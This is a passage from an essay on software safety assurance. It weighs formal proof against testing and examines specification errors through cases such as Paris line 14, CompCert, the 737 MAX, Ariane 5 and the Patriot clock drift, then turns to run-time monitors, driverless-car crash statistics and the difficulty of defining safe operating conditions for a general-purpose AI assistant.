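| Paris line 14 | Over 110,000 | 86,000 | 27,800 | About 90% |
| Roissy, control of track sections | 256,653, with comments | 186,440 | 62,056 | Not given |
| Roissy, alarm control | 65,722, with comments | 50,085 | 12,811 | Not given |
| Typical train protection software | About 101,000 | Not given | 23,000 | 83% |

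The last row comes from Lecomte and colleagues. In such a project, about 3,900 obligations need a person's help. Developers also add about 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and people must prove about 450 of these by hand. A false rule could make the prover accept a false proof.

Line 14 is famous mainly because its developers reportedly never found a bug after finishing the proofs. Lecomte writes that none appeared in functional validation, in integration, in tests on the line or in service, and that the safety software was still version 1.0 in 2007. Lecomte and colleagues repeated the claim almost word for word in 2020. Bonvoisin says the software has "never needed any modification", but cites a 1999 conference paper, which can cover only about the first year of service.

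All of these people had reasons to report success. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which maintains Atelier B and sells expertise in using it, and Bonvoisin works for RATP, which paid for the tool. Nobody independent seems to have published an audit of the software or its fault records.

The claim is probably still true of dangerous bugs, since a collision on a driverless metro would be hard to hide. Outsiders would be less likely to hear of a bug that only stopped trains occasionally. The claim covers only the safety software. In the typical project that Lecomte and colleagues describe, developers write another 110,000 lines by hand for functions that don't affect safety.

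Even a perfect service record would not confirm the target failure rate. European standards grade safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and associate SIL 4 with about one dangerous failure per billion hours. If 50 copies of the line 14 software had run continuously from 1998 to 2016 without a failure, they would have logged about 8 million hours in total. By the same formula as for testing, that record would support a claim of less than one failure per 2.6 million hours.

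RATP has also used proof to check software that suppliers had validated in other ways. From 2010 it did this for the train control software of lines 5 and 13. Bonvoisin reports that every use of the method revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, in time to fix them before the software entered service. He gives no counts, and RATP developed the method itself. This is still better evidence for the value of proof than line 14 alone, because proof and conventional validation covered the same programs.

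### The coded processor

Lecomte and colleagues stress that software can't reach SIL 4 by itself, because the hardware running it can fail. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works. French signalling engineers developed the coded processor to detect hardware errors while the program runs.

In a simplified version, the program stores each number x as 97x + s, where s is a signature specific to the variable. A speed of 20 with signature 5 becomes 1,945, and a margin of 3 with signature 11 becomes 302. Their sum is 2,247, which is 97 × 23 + 16. The remainder, 16, is the sum of the two signatures, which the engineers can work out before the program runs.

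A fault that flips one bit of the sum changes it by a power of two. No power of two is a multiple of 97, so the remainder changes too. If the processor adds the wrong variable, the remainder contains the wrong signature. Real systems also add a number that changes every cycle, which reveals out-of-date values. They divide by a far larger number than 97, because a random value would pass this toy check one time in 97.

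A separate circuit checks the remainders. If one is wrong, the circuit withdraws the train's permission to move, and the train brakes. This works well because stopping is safe. However, the check does not catch mistakes in the program. If a programmer adds the margin instead of subtracting it, the check still passes, because the expected remainder comes from the same faulty program.

### What proof saved

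Dehbonei and Mejia say that proof removes the need for unit testing (testing each small part of a program separately) and greatly reduces integration testing. Functional tests are still necessary to check that the software does what the customer needs. Lecomte adds that developers can drop unit tests only if a qualified translator generates the code.

His own project, a controller for platform doors on line 13, had no such translator, so the team still had to test. The model had 3,500 lines and about 1,000 proof obligations. The tool proved 90% of the obligations, and the team proved the rest in two days. The doors then served about 96,000 trains in eight months without an observed fault.

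Bonvoisin estimates that replacing validation tests with proof cut RATP's overall validation work by roughly 25%. The first use on a project costs about as much as conventional methods, and the savings come when engineers have to recheck the software after a change. The biggest reported saving is in checking configuration data, such as the positions of signals. According to Lecomte and colleagues, checking this data by hand usually took over six months, while a computer needs minutes once someone has written the rules formally. None of these sources gives a total cost per line to compare with seL4's.

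### The Cambrian line in 2017

Late on 19 October 2017, the Cambrian radio block centre restarted itself, as its designers intended. The restart erased its list of temporary speed limits. A second computer, called GEST, should have sent the list again but didn't, and the next morning four trains ran without the limits. One of them travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h limit meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see trains coming. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported a problem with his display.

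The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed the radio block centre to SIL 4 but GEST only to SIL 2. To make up the difference, it relied on the signallers to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list after every restart. But a single part of the GEST program both sent the limits to the radio block centre and updated the screen. When that part stopped, the limits never arrived. The screen went on showing the old ones as active, so the signallers' check could not have revealed the problem.

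RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped this part of the program. It couldn't confirm this, because staff had deleted the data while getting the trains running again. The design was flawed whatever the trigger. The check was only useful if the screen got its data by a separate route, and nobody had written that requirement down. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and the developers in Spain probably didn't know that a separate route was needed.

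The system had gone through a good deal of assurance. Ansaldo worked under EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, with staged reviews and tests. RAIB mentions no proof of the kind used on line 14. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised a concern in its most serious category because it had not seen a full assessment of GEST. Ansaldo had no separate safety case for GEST, so it supplied a review from a French high-speed line that was due to use the same product, and the assessor accepted it. Engineers changed the French line's radio block centre to keep the limits through a restart before the new signalling there entered service, but nobody made the same change in Wales.

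RAIB recommended a technical fix to end the reliance on staff procedures. The rail regulator reported that recommendation as closed in a letter, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024).

### The Hong Kong collision in 2019

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided at a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong. The operator, MTR, was practising with a new signalling system while the line was closed to passengers. One train was moving at 19 km/h and the other at 31. Both drivers went to hospital for a check and left the same day.

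EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the government department that regulates railway safety, explains the cause. Two computers normally controlled each area, with the second ready to take over from the first. The new system added a third in case both failed. The designers chose not to copy all the data to the third computer, so that bad data could not disable all three. When it took over, it had to rebuild the missing data, including the list of places where trains' paths conflict. Because of a programming error in a change from July 2017, it never ran the routine that did this. Its data therefore didn't list the crossover as a place of conflict, and it let both trains in.

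The contract required the software to meet EN 50128 and a related safety standard, and the contractor had issued a safety case and a safety certificate. Consultants hired by EMSD found that the development had met neither standard. The design documents did not mention that the third computer had to rebuild the list of conflicts, so reviewers had no such requirement to check the code against. The contractor had not fully assessed the risks of the third computer, and nobody had fully simulated conflicting routes after that computer took over.

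MTR's independent assessor had warned in October 2018 that weaknesses in the safety work could lead to an accident. In February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, it said it was not convinced the system fully met the standards. But it had been hired to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests with trains. MTR postponed the opening and continued the exercises.

Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that MTR's own inquiry blamed the contractor Thales for three errors in the 2017 change. EMSD agreed about the programming error but said MTR should not rely too much on its contractor.

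MTR had asked for the third computer to meet its strict targets for keeping trains running. With the first two computers down, the trains could have stopped safely, but the third computer let them collide.

A proof might well have caught the programming error, but only with the right invariant. The invariant "No two trains are in the same place of conflict" would not have been enough, because it is true wherever the trains are if the list of conflicts is empty. The developers would also have needed to prove that the list matched the track after every takeover.

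## Correct programs and wrong specifications

The weakness of the Hong Kong invariant can affect any proof. Let S be the specification, A the assumptions about everything around the program, and R what people need in the world. A proof establishes only the first of these statements:

1. If A is true, the program does S.
2. A is true.
3. Doing S is enough to achieve R.

All three have to hold before anyone can be sure of R. Testing has the same limitation, since testers usually take the expected results from the specification. If the specification is wrong, a program that passes every check will have the same mistake.

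### Missing requirements, wrong requirements and false assumptions

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so the data survives if one crashes.

The specification for IronFleet, one of the systems, didn't require servers to recognise duplicate requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so without this check a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code did include the check, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched it off by changing seven lines, the broken program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of the property they had proved didn't cover duplicates.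 An application that relied on the usual definition would still have got wrong results.

The American space probe Mariner 1, launched towards Venus in 1962, had an error in its specification. According to Air & Space's *Practicing Safe Software*, the guidance equations lacked a bar over one symbol. The bar meant "use the average", so the programmer coded the equations without averaging. The mistake mattered only because one of two radar systems also failed during the launch. With averaging, the other radar would have been enough.

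The other two systems were built on false assumptions about neighbouring components. Verdi's server treated each read from the network as a client's whole request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to interpret a fragment. Chapar's servers depended on a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from every client of the server that missed it.

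### The trim function of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they are mounted further forward. They tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is already high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to counter this. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

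In October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, part of the flight-control software, pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, and 346 people died in the two accidents. Both times, MCAS responded to a high reading as its designers had specified, so it would have passed a test against that specification.

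The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control, in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two classes below catastrophic. Aviation targets allow major failures to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it had not simulated a faulty sensor, which also sets off stall and airspeed warnings. Indonesia's investigators criticised both the assumption about pilots and the reliance on one sensor.

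The specification was wrong in what it let MCAS do, and it relied on false assumptions about the sensor and the crew. Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, lists the 737 MAX among significant software failures (2024), but she classifies failures by how the system behaved. She notes that the root causes, such as why someone programmed the system that way, may not all be software.

### Causes of errors on Voyager and Galileo

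In 1993 Robyn Lutz studied safety-related software errors in NASA's Voyager and Galileo missions to the outer planets. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog summary of her paper, reports 87 such errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Earlier checks had missed all of them, but engineers found them in integration and system testing, before they could do harm.

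Lutz traced each error to a human mistake and then to a weakness in the development process. In the largest group, 52% of the errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, a function was present but behaved incorrectly. Others were missing operations, often a check that an input was reasonable. Some were wrong values for a condition or limit, like the mistaken acceleration limit in the Shuttle software. Of these errors, 73% were safety-related. The rest of the errors were faulty interactions with other components.

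Most of the faulty interactions came from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. The other errors happened mainly because developers had misunderstood the requirements or failed to recognise them. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort involved a requirement that nobody had identified.

A proof could have caught some of these errors, because in many cases the code departed from correctly written requirements. It would have helped less where the developers had misunderstood a requirement, since whoever wrote the formal specification might have misunderstood it too. And it could not have caught a missing requirement that nobody had thought of.

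Other studies found similar results. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) examined about 700 errors in four commercial measurement and control products. It identified four main error mechanisms, two involving misunderstood interfaces and two involving misunderstood functions. An article published by NASA (2013) reports that most of the 130 root causes in a review of spacecraft software involved poor understanding of a function or interface rather than coding errors. In a more recent collection of incidents, NASA attributes 40% of the errors to missing code, including code for missing requirements. None of those incidents came from a compiler, operating system or programming language.

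These studies classify causes differently, and the classification depends on how far back the investigator looks. Leveson, who ran the experiment on student programs with Knight, found that several accident reports implicated the software but never investigated how its developers had worked. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but it's fairly clear that misunderstood and missing requirements cause a large share of dangerous software errors. Rushby's conclusion that essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements is more extreme but consistent with this.

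### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent over eight months reviewing and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | A client disguises several commands as one |
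| Shim layer, disk operations | 3 | The server deletes its old saved data before the new data is safely on disk |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A message to a server that has fallen behind is too large to send |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing forbids carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Protocols (the proved rules for keeping copies consistent) | 0 | – |

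Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, although these systems are meant to keep running when something fails. None of the 11 were in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

The worst of the tool bugs could invalidate every proof. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that reported zero errors, so it missed the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed this way, the tool would accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's own package could trigger the bug because it included a prover that crashed on startup.

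One of the resource bugs is hard to classify. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the leading server ran out of memory and crashed. A tool had generated the function from proved code, but the proof didn't cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the memory belongs to the surrounding system, though users would see a proved function crash.

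Nobody found a protocol bug in the verified prototypes, which is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and all four had protocol bugs. But these made up only 12 of the 555 sampled bugs, or about 2%. Another 390 were in storage and management tools, and the verified prototypes had few such features. So proof seems to have removed a small but serious class of bugs, and it would have to cover far more code to remove most of the rest.

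### Testing compilers with random programs

A compiler bug can introduce a defect into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the C program should.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. This approach depends on compilers rarely making the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's student programs often failed on the same inputs, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

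Every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They reported over 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Fonseca and colleagues attributed 11 of the bugs to CompCert. These counts don't measure the compilers' relative quality, because Yang and colleagues concentrated on GCC and LLVM and usually stopped testing a commercial compiler after finding a few bugs.

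Six of CompCert's bugs made it produce wrong code. They were in its front end, the part that reads the C program, which the proof didn't cover at the time. In one case, CompCert mistranslated a comparison between −1 and a number that could only be 0 or 1, because it ignored the effect of the minus sign. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit in 16 bits. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject a number that was too large, and it did. The remaining bugs made the compiler crash.

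Csmith mainly tests the middle of a compiler, where the program is rearranged to run faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert, whose proof covered that part. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code bugs. This is unusually good evidence that proof prevents bugs, because they tested proved and unproved compilers with the same tool.

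CompCert's main developer also extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to these bugs, but some of the compiler remained unproved. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists things users still have to trust, including part of the front end, the last expansion into processor instructions and the formal definition of C. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) adds that the guarantee covers only programs without undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which C specifies no result, such as reading past the end of an array.

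Engineers of safety systems consider the remaining risk acceptable. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert in a control platform for nuclear plants. The platform's developers strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions.

### Defects at the edge of a proof

In both studies, defects almost disappeared from the proved parts and remained where those parts met something unproved. The record of seL4 looks similar, and its proof also depends on assumptions about its surroundings. These results are a strong argument for proof. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proved component can violate a proved property only if someone makes a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the tools. Two matching mistakes are much less likely than one, though perhaps more likely than if they were independent, because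 the same person may misunderstand a requirement both times.

It also means testers know which parts to test. The specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues' tests for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Derek Jones (2017), in the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, argued for comparing techniques by which produces the most reliable software for the same resources, rather than comparing verified systems with ordinary ones. He's right that neither study does this. They show that proof works on the parts of a system it covers, but a team that spent the same money on testing might have produced more reliable software overall.

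Developers can also extend the verified part of a system by proving the neighbouring component correct. *Granite* (2026) describes a verified processor whose users still have to trust a contract of about 700 lines that defines how its instructions behave. If someone connects the processor's proof to a proof about the software, users no longer need to trust the contract, because it becomes an intermediate step in the combined proof. They still have to trust the proof checker and the model of the external world, and no amount of further proof can remove the need for some such model.

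### How anyone knows a specification is right

Nobody can prove that a specification describes what people need, because a proof relates one formal statement to another and the need isn't a formal statement. Writing the need down formally just produces another specification to check. Engineers therefore rely on several weaker methods.

The most common way to find errors in a specification is review. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, describe the usual procedure, in which several people search the document separately and then meet to collect what they found. Most reviewers use a checklist or no set method, and Porter and Votta call both approaches unsystematic. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, includes questions such as whether the specification covers out-of-range values for every input, and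 what the software should do if an expected input never arrives. These are good questions, but they wouldn't have caught the tank controller's problem with the bitten cable, because the dead sensor still sent its reading on time and the specification allowed a reading of zero.

Prototypes and simulations let people see what a specification implies before they depend on it. The seL4 team ran real programs on its Haskell prototype, and Shuttle crews found dangerous mistakes while using simulators. But a simulation includes only the situations someone thought to build into it, and Boeing's left out the warnings a bad sensor would set off. NASA recommends testing with real sensors connected and with abnormal situations, to find logic that is missing because nobody anticipated the need for it.

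Engineers can also test the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that breaks a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing something. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that passed with the duplicate check disabled. They also proved that IronFleet's specification allowed a single operation to move a counter to any value, but somebody still had to recognise that result as absurd.

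Operating experience is the only method that compares the specification with the world itself. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, write that engineers of complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Their *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines requirements that engineers changed on seven spacecraft because of anomalies after launch. Engineers can often send new software to a spacecraft in flight, but a discovery may come too late to help anyone on board. Experience also covers only what has happened so far. The 737 MAX, for example, had carried passengers for about 17 months before the Lion Air crash.

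## The operating conditions for which software is assured

Evidence about software holds only within an operating envelope, so an assurance claim always has the form "if conditions and inputs stay within these bounds, the system has this property". The bounds are roughly the inputs tested, in the proportions tested, when the evidence comes from testing, and the assumptions of the proof when it comes from a proof.

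### Leaving the envelope, or a wrong specification inside it

The tank controller is assured for flows of up to 100 litres a minute, so a customer who connects it to a larger main takes it outside its assured operating conditions. Someone then has to stop the customer or gather new evidence that covers higher flows. The bitten sensor cable, by contrast, revealed an error in the specification for conditions the assurance already covered, and someone has to correct that error.

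We can tell the two apart by asking whether the failure happened within bounds stated beforehand. If the bounds could be set afterwards, a manufacturer could excuse any failure by declaring that the conditions that caused it, such as dead sensors, had always been outside them.

### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up 39 seconds after its main engine began its ignition sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had taken its software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

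Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without realigning the sensors, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

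The failure then went as follows:

1. The alignment function calculated a number, the horizontal bias, that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger than before.
2. The program converted the number from a 64-bit floating-point format, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too big, and the processor reported an error.
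3. No code handled the error at that point, so the general rule for errors applied: report the failure, save the details and shut down the processor.
4. The standby unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters came loose and the self-destruct system fired.

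The developers had known such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and reasoned that this was safe because the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the source code contained no reference to this reasoning, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, and the simulations of complete flights used a software model instead of the actual unit.

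The Ariane 5 accident is a borderline case. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a web page about it, describes the variable as leaving the bounds planned for Ariane 4, while Lions's board blamed "specification and design errors". I think there were two separate mistakes. The conversion had been soundly justified for Ariane 4 but was used outside those conditions. The shutdown rule was wrong even on Ariane 4, though no software error ever triggered it there. It treated every error as a random hardware fault, which an identical spare can cover, but a software error disables both units.

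Lions adds that the unit's specification listed no limits on its use, and that such a list should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. A formal proof would have needed one, because proving that the conversion never fails requires assuming a maximum value for the horizontal bias. If the proof had assumed Ariane 4's maximum, it would have succeeded and Ariane 5 would still have crashed, unless an engineer had compared the written assumption with Ariane 5's trajectory.

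### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains that Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour and to spend only a few hours at each site. Scuds fly at about 3,750 miles per hour, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours.

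Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, 0.000110011001100…, and the computer's registers had only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out in 1992 that the stored value kept 23 digits after the point, which makes it slightly too small:

0.1 − 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954

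A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the clock error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

After detecting a missile, the radar predicted where it would appear next and ignored everything outside a window around that point. A timing error moves the window by the missile's speed multiplied by the error. The distances GAO reports imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but its text gives 3,750 miles per hour, which is 1,676 metres per second.

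| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Window shift, GAO (metres) | Window shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

Skeel noticed that this can't be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the times recorded for both pulses are too small by the same proportion, the error nearly cancels. Over ten seconds, the remaining error would be about a hundred-thousandth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two centimetres.

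The error failed to cancel because programmers had adapted the software to fast missiles. They had added a more accurate time conversion, but not in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full 0.343 seconds remained. The change was meant to extend the system's operating conditions to faster targets, but it also shortened the time the system could safely run.

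On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target at a 50% shift, so it could run for about 8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours. Army officials corrected the software but never calculated that limit, because they assumed other users didn't run the system for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran the day after the attack.

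Even with an accurate clock, the Patriot might not have stopped the Scud that hit the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70% of the Scuds.

### Checks, restricted modes and simple backups

The most direct way to keep a system within its assured operating conditions is to check its inputs. The tank controller could close the valve and sound an alarm whenever the flow exceeds 100 litres a minute. It could instead enter a restricted mode, partly closing the valve to bring the flow back under the limit. Lions's board similarly recommended that the inertial units keep sending their best estimates after an error instead of stopping.

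Developers can also widen the range of operating conditions gradually. NASA describes this as the normal approach for aircraft, which test pilots take to new speeds in small, controlled steps. The Shuttle was an exception because its first orbital flight covered the entire range from hypersonic to subsonic.

Input checks don't help much if a program is too complex for anyone to verify, because it may do something dangerous with an ordinary input. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks such a program as it runs and switches control to a simpler, trusted one before harm occurs. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains his version, the Simplex architecture, with a sorting problem. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that we can't verify and a slow one that we can. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange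 the items, not add, delete or change any. A verified check then confirms in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is full of defects.

For a machine that moves, it may be impossible to check whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor makes an easier check, rejecting any command after which the simple controller could not keep the machine stable. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal control software is new and complex, but a second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had over 25 years of service. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

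In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's earlier work, Foo stresses that the benefit comes from the simple, reliable core, not from having different programs. Relying on such a core avoids much of the trouble with N-version programming, where the versions are about equally complex and tend to fail on the same inputs.

Run-time assurance requires a monitor that detects a boundary early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 1,000 litres and the valve takes three seconds to close, with water entering at full flow until it does. At 100 litres a minute, five more litres enter, so the monitor must start closing the valve by the time the tank contains 995 litres. If the flow is 300 litres a minute and the monitor still acts at 995 litres, 15 litres enter and the tank overflows by ten. The monitor therefore has its own operating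 envelope, and it can fail to prevent an overflow if the flow is higher than assumed.

Ariane 5 detected its error but had no safe fallback, because a rocket can't stop as a train can. The Patriot battery had a fairly safe fallback, a restart that took about a minute, but nobody had told its crew where the boundary was. Sha adds that faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and that the simple controller must always get to run in time.

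### Driverless cars

Driverless cars depend heavily on neural networks, which are trained on examples rather than programmed with rules. Nobody can specify exactly what every pedestrian looks like, but developers can declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive itself, such as certain cities, types of road and weather.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far test cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the usual formula for rare failures, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

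Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which makes the test longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement at that level of confidence. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries takes only 161 million miles. These figures apply to cars that can drive anywhere a person can. A car with a restricted domain has to be compared with the human rate for similar driving.

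Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions with an injury, at 48%.

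The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo counts their crashes from police reports, leaves out freeway driving, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises its count of their injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but the crash reports and mileage are public, and the method has been published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes it after 56.7 million miles of driving. The difference in serious crashes is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the difference would remain if Waymo's cars were compared with sober, attentive drivers in new cars.

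Waymo said in an earlier announcement that the human drivers faced "the same driving conditions". This overstates the similarity, because the data don't adjust for time of day and crash rates are higher late at night. Thomas had raised this problem in the mailing-list thread *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), saying that test miles count only if they cover the same range and frequency of conditions as the human miles. Waymo's cities also have little snow, so the results can't support a claim about driving in snow.

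The results also do not establish a low death rate. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The miles also come from many versions of the software and hardware, so they are weaker evidence about the version now on the road. A contributor to the 2025 mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that Kalra and Paddock's calculation is unrealistic because it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. But the contributor also finds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

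A driverless taxi can easily detect some edges of its operating domain, because a map shows where the city ends and which roads are freeways. It is much harder for the car to detect that a street scene differs in some important way from everything in its training. Waymo's cars can request advice from a person in unusual situations, but only if they detect that the situation is unusual. Stopping is often a safe fallback, though a stopped car can also cause a crash.

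### A general-purpose assistant

Operating conditions are hard to define for an AI assistant that people can ask to do almost anything. Its developers could limit the languages it accepts, the length of a request and the tools it can use, and an ordinary program could check those limits. But an enormous range of situations would still fall within them. A request to delete some old files reads the same whether or not anyone has a backup, but deleting them does more harm if no one does.

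It is also uncertain whether the fallback would be safe. Declining to answer a question is usually harmless, but stopping halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system might do more damage than finishing. Developers could restrict the assistant's actions, much as Sha's fast sorting program can only rearrange a list. That would work for harms they can define in advance and detect in time, but each restriction would also rule out some useful work. It is unclear how developers could specify the range of conditions their tests cover for the actions that remain.

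## Why high assurance has stayed with small, stable systems

The systems with the strongest evidence behind them are mostly small and mostly slow to change. Three larger systems show how far their methods would have to scale. Ward (2012), in *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program*, reports that the Boeing 777 has four million lines of code, though the Boeing counts come from a private email. AVSI, a research group of aerospace companies, reports in *About SAVI* that the F-35 fighter has about 175 times as many lines as the older F-16.

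| System | Lines of code | Main source of assurance | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | About 10,000 | Proof | Frequent small changes; large features take years to prove |
| Paris line 14, safety software | 86,000 | Proof (B method) | Reportedly none from 1998 to 2007 |
| Space Shuttle flight software | 420,000 | Inspection, independent tests, audits | 2–3% of lines in a typical yearly release |
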